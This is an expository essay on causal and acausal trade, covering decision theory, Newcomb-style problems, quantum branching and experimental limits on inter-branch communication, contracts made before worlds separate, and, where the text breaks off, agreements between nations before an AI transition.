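# Causal and Acausal Trade Between Agents in Different Branches or Worlds

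## What makes a trade causal or acausal

Causal trade is exchange between parties who can affect each other, and it includes nearly all ordinary trade. Acausal trade is a proposed form of mutual benefit between parties who cannot affect each other. Each does something the other values because it predicts that the other does the same. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. It is usually applied to agents in different histories of a universe that keeps dividing, or in regions of space so distant that no signal will ever pass between them. The definition on the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has included the word "speculative" since its first version. The word is fair because parties who never come into contact cannot confirm that they have traded.

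### A barter of two caps

A trade needs at least two people and two things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose owns a red cap and wants a blue one. Each would rather have both caps than one, and one than none. A utility function represents such preferences by giving each outcome a number according to how much an agent values it. Suppose each values their own cap at V and the other's cap at kV, with k greater than 1. Swapping caps then raises each person's utility from V to kV, so each gains (k − 1)V from the trade. With V = 1 and k = 3, each goes from 1 to 3, although there are no more caps than before.

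Suppose that Bill and Rose must decide separately, at the same moment, whether to hand over a cap. If Rose gives hers up, Bill can keep his own as well and end with V + kV, which is 4 in the example, against 3 for a swap. If she keeps hers, Bill ends with 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it up. Bill does better by keeping his cap in either case. The same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps and miss the gain from trading. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who would both do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Game theorists call the generous move "cooperating" and the other "defecting".

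Real barterers escape the dilemma because they are in contact. Contact lets Bill and Rose exchange the caps, discuss terms beforehand, inspect each other's caps and judge each other's honesty. It also lets Bill hold on to his cap until Rose lets go of hers, and this removes the dilemma. Each delivery then depends on the other, so neither of them can end up with both caps or with none, and the only choice left is between V and kV.

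Being able to agree on terms and exchange goods achieves little if neither party can check what the other has delivered before handing over their own goods. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes a buyer and a dealer who agree on terms, then leave their bags at two separate spots in a forest and collect each other's. They will never meet or deal again, and neither can look into the other's bag before leaving their own. Each gets 2 points if both bags are full and 0 if both are empty. If only one party cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the victim loses 1. Each party therefore scores higher by leaving an empty bag, whatever the other does.

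If the pair instead repeat the exchange every month, each delivery can depend on earlier ones, since an empty bag in March can lead to an empty bag in April. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod set computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shortest program won. It cooperated on the first move and then copied the other player's previous move. But Hofstadter also imagines the buyer secretly learning that the dealer will soon die. The buyer is then tempted again to leave an empty bag, because there may be no later delivery to lose.

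### What counts as another world

In acausal trade, a world is any region or history whose inhabitants cannot affect those of another. LessWrong's reference page *Acausal Trade* mentions several kinds of world. They differ in whether their inhabitants share a past, when they could have made arrangements, and whether they could share a future, when they could settle what they owe each other.

Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. The branches share a past, so two people on either side of a split remember the same childhood, because they were one person until then. After the split, the branches run almost independently and, for practical purposes, never rejoin.

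Distance can also separate worlds. Nothing travels faster than light, and because space is expanding, some places are already too far away for any signal from here to ever reach them. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024) notes that the whole universe is probably much larger than the part people can observe, and perhaps infinite. Regions separated this way may share a distant past. They may also share a limited future, since light from both can reach a place between them even though neither ever sees the other.

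Other universes, with their own space and perhaps their own physical laws, need not share either. Merely possible worlds are ways things could have gone but did not. One can describe a world with the same history as ours up to a coin toss, where the coin fell tails instead of heads, but it has no inhabitants to trade with unless it also exists as a branch or a distant region.

A would-be trader also has to decide how much weight to give each world. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Ngo (2024) notes that a quantum multiverse has a built-in weighting, whereas comparing universes of different types may require arbitrary choices. Ngo does not think this rules out trade, as long as different civilisations arrive at similar weightings.

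### Playing against a copy

When neither party can make its delivery depend on the other's, each can rely only on what it can work out about the other. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the clearest case. An agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Both know that they reason in the same way, and each must either cooperate or defect, with payoffs in dollars.

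| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The agent averages each act's possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that the twin cooperates. The agent can't affect the twin, so *q* is the same whichever act she chooses. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars to her, and defecting is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

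Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news about what will happen. An EDT agent therefore uses a different probability, *p*, the chance that the twin's choice matches hers. She can expect 1,000,000*p* if she cooperates and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p* if she defects. Cooperating is better whenever *p* is above 0.5005, so the other player's choice needs to match hers only slightly more than half the time. The threshold is this low largely because the stakes are lopsided. For the two caps with k = 3, cooperating is better only if *p* is above 2/3. In general, *p* has to exceed (k + 1)/2k, which approaches 1 as the gain from trade shrinks.

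Yudkowsky and Soares give a different argument for cooperating. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the mind of anyone who predicts it. She recognises that she and her twin are following the same reasoning, and asks which conclusion would be best. If the reasoning leads them to cooperate, both get a million.

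FDT and EDT give different answers when a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while an FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not depend on anyone's reasoning. FDT's answer looks better, but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that FDT agents need to know which other decisions follow logically from theirs, and that nobody can yet explain how they could find this out, even in principle.

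Causal decision theorists accept the arithmetic but deny that it settles whether to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with a twin is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause it, and a good decision aims at the outcome itself. The theory's defenders can grant that a sensible person would cultivate a cooperative disposition in advance, but they still hold that the cooperative act is a mistake. The philosopher David Lewis took the hardest line, holding that defecting is rational no matter how alike the two prisoners are.

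Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, answered Lewis by imagining a universe whose two halves mirror each other exactly. A person there who throws a stone ensures that a double throws one too, though the first throw does not cause the second. Leslie called this "quasi-causing". If pressing a button really did cause a replica to press the matching button, Leslie argued, nobody would reason "I do better by defecting whatever the replica does", because the replica's choice would depend on their own. Leslie held that this reasoning fails equally when the replica's choice matches without being caused to. With payoffs in the same proportions as in the table, Leslie would cooperate even if the replica failed to match 49% of the time, which agrees with the EDT threshold.

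The analogy is strong, but it assumes that guaranteeing an outcome matters as much as causing it when one is deciding what to do, which Lewis denied. Philosophers have not settled this question, so the case for acausal trade is disputed too. Someone who agrees with Lewis may still help distant strangers out of kindness, but cannot hope to gain anything in return by helping them.

### From copies to predictors

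A copy is only one kind of good predictor. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. CDT agents take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, while EDT and FDT agents take only the opaque box. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), Lewis argued that the two problems are the same, with each prisoner's choice serving as a prediction of the other's.

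For trade, the predictor only has to contain an accurate model of the agent's reasoning; she need not resemble the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe, both of which return 7336 for 6288 + 1048.

The earlier literature relied on similarity between the players. In a 1983 column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter argued that if a symmetrical game has a rational answer, it is the same for every rational player, so each should pick the move that is best when everyone makes it. He called this "superrationality" and tested it on twenty friends, who played a prisoner's dilemma by telephone for real money. If all had cooperated, each would have won $57. Instead, fourteen defected and won $43 each, while the six cooperators won $15 each. So people who know that the others are intelligent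 do not reliably arrive at superrationality, and some of the six cooperated for what Hofstadter thought were the wrong reasons.

Gary Drescher developed the idea further in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), where he argued that it can make sense to act for the sake of things one's action cannot cause. He added that the person who benefits from one's cooperation may not be the person whose cooperation one hopes for. Drescher knew of no satisfactory account of how far this holds among people of ordinary, limited rationality.

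Acausal trade does not require the agents to be alike. In LessWrong's definition, two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no way of communicating and no direct evidence that the other exists. Their utility functions may be quite different, and this difference gives them something to trade.

Trade between worlds also requires each agent to care about what happens in the other's world. If Bill and Rose live in different worlds, Rose cannot send Bill a cap. She can only change something in her own world. Bill gains from that if he wants more red caps to exist anywhere, but not if he only wants one on his own head. Ngo's example meets this condition. One civilisation values happiness and lets its people live contentedly in illusions, while another values truth and lets its people live miserably without any. Each could promote the other's value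 while sacrificing little of its own. Their leaders would strike a bargain if they could meet, and the proposal is that each civilisation keeps its side of that bargain even though they cannot.

Acausal trade requires each party to infer that a suitable partner may exist, which is itself a hard problem, and then to predict what that partner will do. LessWrong's page lists several ways to predict a partner: knowing how its mind works, reasoning from its similarity to one's own mind, simulating it, or knowing only that it is good at pursuing a certain goal. Both parties must be able to make this prediction. If one is going to defect and the other can foresee it, neither gives anything. The standard answer to the suggestion that a party could back out at the last moment is that a good enough predictor will have foreseen that too.

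Finally, each party must care about what happens in places it cannot go. People already care about suffering in countries they will never visit, and about the fate of people long dead. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, builds on such concerns and argues that all the collaborators should maximise one weighted sum of their utility functions. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turns the idea into a bargaining model in which the gains shrink as a party becomes less confident that the other exists.

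A reader commenting under Ngo's post, drawing on an argument by Sylvester Kollin, objects that no real agent can compute what FDT requires. Each agent must therefore approximate, and two agents are very unlikely to use the same approximations unless they are exact copies. But exact copies have the same values, and so have no reason to trade. The twins in the table had something to exchange only because each wanted the money for herself. This is a strong objection to any version of acausal trade that needs identical reasoning on both sides. An EDT agent can trade on a looser correlation, as the figures above show, though it is unclear how anyone would estimate the correlation with strangers whom nobody can observe.

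### Whether ordinary trade is acausal too

Another comment under Ngo's post raises the opposite objection, that complete separation is an edge case and that ordinary trade, like coordination between ancestors and descendants, already fits the acausal model. It argues that rough guesses about other people are enough, without exact simulations. This argument has some merit, since someone who feeds coins into a vending machine believes that a can will drop, and the owner installed the machine believing that people would pay. LessWrong's page likewise allows that one can analyse any trade acausally, by asking which way of deciding would do best on average across all the situations an agent might face, including those in which others make threats and promises. In March 2021 an editor of the EA Forum's definition added wording to distinguish acausal trade from causal trade, because parties to a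 causal trade may also predict each other well.

Prediction occurs in both causal and acausal trade, so it cannot distinguish them. The commenter evand offered a better test in a discussion of *Counterfactual trade*, a 2015 post by the LessWrong user owencb. In causal trade, each transfer is conditional on the other, either directly, as in barter, or through the threat to stop next time. In acausal trade, no causal chain connects the two transfers. Each agent helps those who reason as it does because it believes it will benefit when others who reason that way do the same.

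By this test, the vending machine is clearly a case of causal trade, however much guesswork is involved, because no can drops without the coins. The monthly exchange of bags is also causal. The single exchange in the forest fails the test even though goods change hands, and so does the game between twins, at least while they are deciding. Armstrong (2019), in *“Fully” acausal trade*, reserves the word "fully" for parties who also have no contact afterwards. Trade between ancestors and descendants passes the test in only one direction. The living can decide whether to honour the wishes of the dead based on how the dead treated them, but the dead had to act first, on a guess.

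An acausal trader's giving is also conditional, since it would give nothing to a partner it expected to defect. But it depends on a prediction that the partner will deliver, rather than on actual delivery, so the trader can lose out when the prediction is wrong. A shopkeeper who misjudges a customer can still keep the goods if the customer doesn't pay. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who leaves the thousand dollars behind will find the other box empty one time in a hundred and have no recourse. A trader who gives something up for a partner in another world won't even find out if that partner never existed.

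## Can quantum branches exchange messages or goods?

People on either side of a quantum split know each other better than most traders know their partners, but they have no way to deliver, inspect or withhold anything. If branches could interact after separating, their inhabitants could trade causally instead of relying on prediction. Physicists usually hold that branches cannot do this, because of two features of quantum theory, linearity and decoherence.

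### Why branches lose touch

Quantum theory describes the world by a state, which can be a sum of several alternatives. Each alternative carries a number, its amplitude, and squaring the size of the amplitude gives the alternative's weight. Suppose a measurement leaves the world in the state

*a*|A⟩ + *b*|B⟩

where a detector clicked in branch A and stayed silent in branch B. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how states change over time, is linear, meaning that the future of the sum is the sum of the separate futures. If an hour turns A into A′ and B into B′, it turns the whole state into *a*|A′⟩ + *b*|B′⟩. Nothing about B enters into A′. The people in B can spend the hour however they like, and the people in A will see exactly what they would have seen if B did not exist.

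Alternatives can still combine when they lead to exactly the same arrangement of particles, because their amplitudes then add up or cancel out. This interference produces the striped pattern that electrons make after passing through two slits. But A and B can interfere only if every difference between them disappears, and decoherence makes that practically impossible in everyday conditions. The click disturbs the air, the air disturbs the walls, and light carries a record of the event out of the window, until an enormous number of particles differ between the two branches. *The Quantum Many-Worlds Interpretation, Simply Told* (2026) compares branching to breaking an egg. Reversing either is possible in principle, but nobody has the means to do it.

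Linearity is therefore a law of quantum mechanics, while decoherence is a practical difficulty. Contact between branches might be possible if the law is slightly wrong, or if someone can overcome decoherence with abilities far beyond ours.

### The Everett phone

In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg published a version of quantum mechanics with small nonlinear terms, partly to give experimenters a rival theory to test. Other physicists soon noticed that such terms could allow faster-than-light signals between entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated however far apart they are. Polchinski (1991), in *Weinberg's nonlinear quantum mechanics and the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paradox*, worked out which restrictions would prevent these signals. He found that the same restrictions would allow communication between branches, which he called the "Everett phone".

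James Hartle's *Unitarity and Causality in Generalized Quantum Mechanics for Non-Chronal Spacetimes* (1993) describes how an observer could send a message to another branch under Weinberg's nonlinear version of quantum mechanics. An observer sends an ion through a magnet that sorts it by spin, up or down, and notes the result. There is now one observer who saw "up" and another who saw "down". The "down" observer either flips the ion's spin or leaves it alone. The "up" observer does nothing in the meantime, then measures the spin again. Under Weinberg's theory, the probabilities for this second measurement depend on whether the "down" observer flipped the spin. The "down" observer can therefore send a message by flipping the spin for 1 and leaving it alone for 0. This method fails in linear quantum mechanics because the formula for the "up" observer's probabilities contains no term for what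 the "down" observer did.

An Everett phone could carry designs, test results and promises, but not physical goods such as caps. If each party could both send and receive, either could stop sending once the other sent nothing useful. Trading information between branches would then be causal in the same way as the monthly exchange of bags.

It is less clear whether a coherent theory can contain such a phone. Polchinski found it stranger than faster-than-light signalling but not obviously inconsistent. Mielnik (2000), in a comment on Polchinski's paper, objected that the restrictions do not yield a nonlinear theory free of faster-than-light signals. Kaplan and Rajendran (2021), in *A Causal Framework for Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics*, used quantum field theory instead. In their theory, a charged particle responds to the electromagnetic field around it and also, very weakly, to the average of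 that field over the entire quantum state. The influence spreads no faster than light. Because the average includes every branch, a voltage V switched on in one of two equally weighted branches appears in the other as εV/2, where ε measures how nonlinear the theory is.

### Laboratory limits on nonlinearity

The earliest tests of Weinberg's theory looked for nonlinearity inside single atoms. A spinning nucleus in a magnetic field wobbles like a top, and in linear theory the rate does not depend on the nucleus's tilt. Bollinger, Heinzen and colleagues (1991), in *Atomic Physics Tests of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, compared the rate at two angles in several thousand trapped beryllium ions. After about 110 hours of data, the difference was 3.8 ± 8.3 microhertz, consistent with zero. They concluded that any nonlinear contribution to the energy of the nucleus is below 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ electronvolts,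 less than 4 parts in 10²⁷ of the energy binding each particle in it. Cramer (1991), in *Quantum Telephones to Other Universes, to Times Past*, was not surprised by the early null results and expected any nonlinearity to appear only at much higher energies.

Two papers from 2022 report tests of Kaplan and Rajendran's theory. The experiment in *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry* put a single trapped ion into a superposition and checked whether one part of it acted on the other. It limited ε to about 5.4 × 10⁻¹². The ion's alternatives had not yet decohered, so this did not test contact between branches in the usual sense. *Experimental limit on non-linear state-dependent terms in quantum theory* reports a search closer to the Everett phone, in which the result of a quantum measurement determined a voltage large enough for ordinary instruments to measure.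 The search found no effect and put ε below 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ at 90% confidence.

*An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues, 2024) reports the tightest of these limits, from an experiment with a radio transmitter at Fermilab. Measurements of a qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1, supplied random bits. When a bit was 1, a computer switched on the transmitter. When it was 0, the transmitter stayed off and a detector cooled to about 1.9 degrees above absolute zero checked for a signal from the branch where the bit was 1. The transmission and the check had to happen at the same time for the detector to pick up any signal. The experimenters did not look at the bits, because knowing them could have led them to behave differently in the two branches and weaken the effect. As a control, they used ordinary pseudo-random bits, which should not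 create branches with opposite values.

The detector picked up no excess power, and the limit on ε fell to 1.15 × 10⁻¹², again at 90% confidence. That is about forty times tighter than the 2022 limit from the voltage experiment. At this limit, one volt in one branch would produce at most about 0.6 trillionths of a volt in the other.

A weaker effect could still exist, and there is a larger loophole. Kaplan and Rajendran point out that the average runs over the whole quantum state. If the visible universe grew out of quantum fluctuations, as in the usual theory of cosmic inflation, then our history may be a tiny part of that state, and most of the rest contains no laboratory. The leaked signal would then be too diluted to detect, even if quantum mechanics were nonlinear. Messages between branches would be diluted just as much, so this loophole would not make communication possible. Polchinski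 had already worried that the coupling to all the other branches would drown out practical communication.

### Passing a message by swapping the people

Violaris (2026), in *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches*, argues that messages can cross between branches without any change to the laws of quantum mechanics, provided that someone outside controls both branches. The argument builds on a thought experiment by Eugene Wigner, in which a friend makes a measurement in a sealed laboratory while Wigner, outside, treats the whole laboratory, including the friend, as one quantum system. Violaris first posted the paper in January 2026 and replaced its central procedure in a September 2026 revision.

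In the revised protocol, the friend measures a qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, so both outcomes occur. She enters room 0 if she sees 0 and room 1 if she sees 1. Each room contains a blank sheet of paper. The friend in room 0 thinks of a message, *m*₀, and writes it down, while the friend in room 1 does the same with *m*₁.

Wigner now runs everything in the laboratory backwards except the paper. Each friend returns to the state she was in when she entered her room, before she had thought of anything to write. Apart from the paper, the branches now differ only in the qubit, the room and the friend's record of the outcome, and Wigner knows exactly what those differences are. He flips all three, swapping 0s and 1s, which Violaris calls a partial branch swap. He then runs the laboratory forwards again, and each friend has the same thoughts as before.

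| Stage | One branch | Other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Friend enters room | Room 0, no message in mind, blank paper | Room 1, no message in mind, blank paper |
| Friend writes | Room 0, remembers *m*₀, paper has *m*₀ | Room 1, remembers *m*₁, paper has *m*₁ |
| Wigner reverses | Room 0, no message in mind, paper has *m*₀ | Room 1, no message in mind, paper has *m*₁ |
| Wigner swaps | Room 1, no message in mind, paper has *m*₀ | Room 0, no message in mind, paper has *m*₁ |
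| Wigner reruns | Room 1, remembers *m*₁, paper has *m*₀ | Room 0, remembers *m*₀, paper has *m*₁ |

Listing the room, the friend's memory and the paper in that order, the protocol takes the state

(1/√2)(|0, *m*₀, *m*₀⟩ + |1, *m*₁, *m*₁⟩)

to

(1/√2)(|0, *m*₀, *m*₁⟩ + |1, *m*₁, *m*₀⟩).

Each friend remembers writing one message and finds the other in front of her.

Swapping only the messages would be simpler, but Violaris proves that no single operation can do this for every possible pair. If both friends wrote the same message, the operation would have to leave it unchanged. Since this is true of every message, the operation could never turn one message into another. Wigner would need to know what the friends had written before he could choose the right operation. To swap the friends, he only needs to know how their situations differed when they entered their rooms, and he arranged that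 difference himself.

For the same reason, the sender could not keep her memory in the January version. Only the friend in room 1 wrote a message, and Wigner used the written copy to reset her memory of it to blank before swapping the friends. If he had left the memory in place, it would have been another difference between the branches, one he did not know about and so could not swap. Violaris later recognised that blanking one memory is not enough, because composing a message also alters the rest of a person's brain and surroundings. The September version removes all of those traces by reversing the whole process, then restores each friend's memory by running the process again after the swap.

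The protocol does not change the weight of either message. Each step turns one alternative into one other with the same amplitude, so two branches that start with weights of one half keep those weights. If the split were instead 90% to 10%, the same equations imply that each sheet of paper would keep its message's initial weight, but the friends would swap branches, so the friend from the lighter branch would end up in the heavier one. Violaris leaves open whether some other procedure could shift weight from one message to another.

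Neither friend could carry out the swap herself, because anything she does happens only in her own branch and the protocol requires reversing her own thoughts. The swap requires an outsider who controls the whole laboratory and keeps it sealed.

### From six qubits to a person

The simplest version needs only six qubits and a short sequence of standard operations, and Violaris thinks existing quantum computers can probably run it. One qubit represents the friend's memory and another represents everything else about her mind and laboratory. Such a run would confirm the arithmetic, which nobody has reason to doubt, but it would not involve an actual observer sending a message.

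The protocol would be harder to carry out with a human friend. *The Extended Wigner's Friend, Many- and Single-Worlds and Reasoning from Observation* (Steane, 2025) examines what quantum experiments on a cat would require. Showing interference between two positions of a 4-kilogram cat, 10 centimetres apart for one second, would require knowing or controlling gravity to about 10⁻³³ metres per second squared. Violaris's protocol doesn't need this precision, because gravity disturbs the phase between the two branches, and the messages are exchanged whatever that phase is. But the protocol still requires running a living body backwards. Steane notes that moving a hydrogen atom by a nanometre on the far side of the Milky Way would disturb the motion of a gas, and that a cat contains some 10²⁶ water molecules. A device able to manipulate the cat as such experiments require could also bring a dead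 cat back to life. Steane considers it unknown whether physics allows such a device to be built, and objects to calling the problem merely technical.

Scott Aaronson similarly remarks in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* that an observer who could be held and manipulated in superposition would be radically unlike any physical system people have dealt with. Violaris's more promising suggestion is to encode an observer in a quantum computer, where reversing a process is routine.

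None of this lets ordinary branches communicate. When a quantum event decides whether someone catches a train, no outside observer like Wigner has isolated the station beforehand, and records of the outcome leave at the speed of light. Steane adds that the expansion of the universe eventually puts some of those records beyond anyone's reach. Once the effects of an event have spread about halfway to its cosmic horizon, the branches can no longer influence each other, whatever technology their inhabitants have. *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026), which appeared in April, after Violaris's first version, still takes the usual position that observers in different branches cannot communicate, and this remains true for ordinary branches.

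### Would the swap support trade?

Violaris does not discuss trade, so we have to infer the answer from the protocol. Suppose writing a useful note takes a friend 1 unit of effort and the note is worth 3 units to whoever receives it. If both friends write one, each gains 2 units overall. But each saves 1 unit by leaving her paper blank, whatever the other does, so they face another prisoner's dilemma.

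They can't resolve it by negotiating during the exchange, because both have to finish writing before either reads anything. They could agree on terms before the measurement, while they are still one person, but something would still have to make them keep the agreement. Each friend can see what she has received only after it is too late to change her own note. Violaris leaves open whether later messages could respond to earlier ones. If so, a friend who received a blank sheet could send one back, as in the monthly exchange of bags.

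Wigner cannot enforce a deal by, for instance, swapping the friends only if both sheets have writing on them, because his operation must be linear. Its effect on a branch with a full sheet cannot depend on whether the sheet in the other branch is full or blank. Looking at the sheets first would not help, since there would then be two Wigners, one in each branch, and neither could control the other's laboratory.

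Wigner could make the swap depend on the sheet in the same branch, but that would reward a friend who cheats by not writing a note. Suppose the friend in room 1 writes a note and the friend in room 0 does not. Wigner leaves the branch with the blank sheet unchanged. In the other branch, he turns the friend who wrote the note into a second copy of the friend from room 0, who finds the note in front of her. Both branches then contain a friend who remembers being in room 0, and neither remembers writing the note.

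So Wigner's swap puts the friends in contact, but any trade between them is acausal. As in the single exchange of bags in the forest, neither delivery depends on the other, so each friend has to predict what her counterpart will do. She has unusually good grounds for a prediction because the two were the same person minutes earlier. The threshold for an EDT agent to write the note is a 2/3 chance of a matching choice, the same as for the two caps.

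It is also doubtful that any goods have moved. The paper stays in its branch, as would anything else that Wigner left out of both the reversal and the swap. The friend in room 0 might sew a cap from cloth set aside for the purpose. If Wigner could undo every other trace of the sewing, the friend who remembers room 1 might end up wearing the cap, but each branch would still contain as much cloth as before.

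Violaris notes that one can describe the swap either as moving each friend into the other's branch or as turning each friend into the other, and does not choose between the descriptions. Running the same steps with only one branch favours the second. Suppose the qubit starts as a definite 0. The friend enters room 0 and writes *m*₀, and Wigner reverses, flips and reruns the laboratory. The result is a friend in room 1 who remembers writing *m*₁ and is looking at a sheet that reads *m*₀. One of the two branches in the full protocol ends with exactly this result, but here there is no other branch that anything could have come from.

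The same case weakens another use Violaris proposes for the protocol. Violaris argues that a friend who found an unfamiliar mathematical proof on her paper would have evidence that her counterpart existed in another branch, because someone must have created the new knowledge. But in the one-branch case, the person who occupied the same branch before Wigner's flip wrote the proof. The friend could therefore conclude that somebody wrote it, but not that a second branch ever existed.

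Whether the friends gain anything from each other then depends on whom each regards as her future self. If the friend in room 0 identifies with whoever will later remember room 0, she may receive a note from the other branch, so she has a trading partner. If she expects to stay in her own branch and acquire someone else's memories, she will read her own note, so she has reason to write a good one whatever her counterpart does.

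## Deals made before worlds separate, and deals made too late

Wigner's friend could agree on terms with herself before the measurement, but nothing would make either of her successors keep them. People outside the laboratory have courts, banks and written contracts, which a quantum split copies into every branch. Two people who sign a contract before the split can therefore bind successors who will never be in contact.

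### Insurance before a quantum coin toss

Suppose Bill and Rose are about to measure a particle that is equally likely to come out "up" or "down". If it comes out up, Bill receives 100 units of some good and Rose receives nothing. If it comes out down, Rose receives the 100 units. Each values *x* units at √*x*, so the first 25 units are worth as much to them as the next 75. Without an agreement, each has an expected utility of

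½√100 + ½√0 = 5

If they first sign a contract to share equally, each has 50 units in both branches, and expected utility rises to √50, or about 7.07. Without a contract, the gamble is worth the same to each of them as a guaranteed 25 units, so either would accept any guaranteed share above 25. Even a contract under which the winner hands over just 10 units raises each one's expected utility to about 6.32.

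| | Up branch | Down branch |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | Bill 100, Rose 0 | Bill 0, Rose 100 |
| **Equal sharing** | Bill 50, Rose 50 | Bill 50, Rose 50 |

Each branch contains 100 units with or without the contract. In the up branch, Bill hands 50 units to that branch's Rose, and if he refuses, a court there can make him pay. In the down branch, Rose pays Bill under that branch's copy of the contract. No goods cross between the branches, and neither court needs to know what the other has done.

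The two payments do not depend on each other. If the courts collapsed in the up branch, Rose would still have to pay in the down branch. But Bill and Rose signed in the same room, and each could withhold a signature until the other signed, so their exchange of promises was causal. It would have been just as worthwhile, as ordinary insurance, if the many-worlds interpretation were false and only one outcome occurred.

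The calculation assumes that Bill and Rose treat the weights of the branches like probabilities. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, denies that rationality requires this. Someone who believes in many worlds may care about the whole collection of branches, not only about what happens within each one. If Bill wanted above all to complete a 100-unit project in at least one branch, he would refuse to share, because without the contract he is certain to do so.

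Bill and Rose can also sign after the particle has gone through the detector, as long as nobody has looked at the result. The branches have already separated by then, but Bill and Rose still have the same reason to sign in each of them. Once they look, the winner has 100 units and would only lose by signing.

### Binding one's successors without a court

A person may be able to bind her successors even when no court can enforce the commitment. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game for twenty players. Each player who cooperates gives the other nineteen $2,000 each, and each player who defects gives herself $5,000. Everyone gets $38,000 if all cooperate and $5,000 if all defect. One morning Omega, an infallible predictor, tells a woman that she will play the next day with nineteen atom-by-atom copies of herself, which Omega will make that night.

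The woman follows CDT and cares only about her own money. By tomorrow none of the twenty players will be able to affect the others, so without a prior commitment they would all defect. Today there is only one of her, and the copies will inherit any change she makes to her character. Omega has left her a manual on self-hypnosis. CDT recommends that she use it to commit herself to cooperating, because this causes all twenty players to cooperate and leaves her $33,000 richer.

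Oesterheld applies this to the many-worlds interpretation near the end of the paper. If the interpretation is true, near-copies of everyone constantly come into existence. A CDT agent who commits herself today affects all her later successors, in every branch. She also has ordinary causal reasons to make her selves tomorrow and thirty years from now cooperate with each other. Oesterheld concludes that she would end up cooperating with a large number of agents in other branches, even though she rejects acausal reasoning.

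The argument requires that, before the split, a single agent changed how she would later decide. The change must last in every branch where she wants cooperation. She must also have cared about what happens in those branches, because the commitment serves her interests and not those of a successor who would like to break it. As Oesterheld acknowledges, the argument does not apply to people or extraterrestrials whose histories were already separate from hers when she committed. By the same reasoning, it does not apply to a version of her who split off the day before she committed.

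*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example of how early the deadline can fall. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes at any time after the birth, because no commitment the agent can make by then will affect the prediction.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, made a similar point with an imaginary brand that causes all who wear it to cooperate with one another. A CDT agent already separated from the others has no reason to accept the brand, but a common ancestor would want all its descendants to wear it, since each would benefit from the others' cooperation. Armstrong thought people capable of precommitment could achieve the same result without the brand. But wearers of brand X need not cooperate with wearers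 of an otherwise identical brand Y, so the descendants would all need compatible commitments.

It is less clear what the successors would do for one another. They cannot send goods, and as long as they want the same things they have nothing to trade. But suppose one future Rose becomes a composer and another a conservationist, and each cares about what happens in both branches. The Rose who precedes them both might want the composer to protect a forest when she can easily do so, and the conservationist to fund an orchestra. She would have to make that commitment before knowing which interests she would develop, then keep it for decades with no court to enforce it. People break resolutions that are much easier to keep, so the argument applies better to agents who can rewrite their own decision-making than to humans. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* is also cautious, saying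 only that CDT "arguably" supports some cooperation between branches.

### Agreements before an AI transition

Parties can also share a past and face an uncertain future without any quantum split. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines agreements that people could make only before, or early in, an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI. These deals are causal because the parties can meet, sign and monitor one another, and they live in the same world afterwards.

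The main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each has some chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side values *r* units at log₁₀ *r*, so it values every tenfold increase equally. At even odds, each side values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each 5,000.

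If *p* is the chance that the United States wins, it will accept no less than 10⁴ᵖ units and China no less than 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The rest of the 10,000 units is the gain they can divide.

| Chance that the US wins | US minimum | China minimum | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
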